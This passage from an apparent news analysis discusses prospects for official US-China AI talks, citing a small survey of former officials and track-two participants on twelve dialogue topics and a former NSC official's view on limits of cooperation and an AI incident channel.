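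Kimmel also asked thirteen people, found through his own contacts and referrals, to rate twelve topics for an official AI dialogue. Seven were former American officials with experience of talks with China, and six worked on unofficial talks or AI safety. The former officials thought only two topics had a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every topic. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result matches the pattern in the unofficial talks, where the people most enthusiastic about cooperation have often spent the least time negotiating with Beijing.

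Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations allow. He says China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. The incident channel is less demanding than a limit, but to use it, either government has to admit to its main rival that one of its best AI systems has gone wrong, before fully understanding why.
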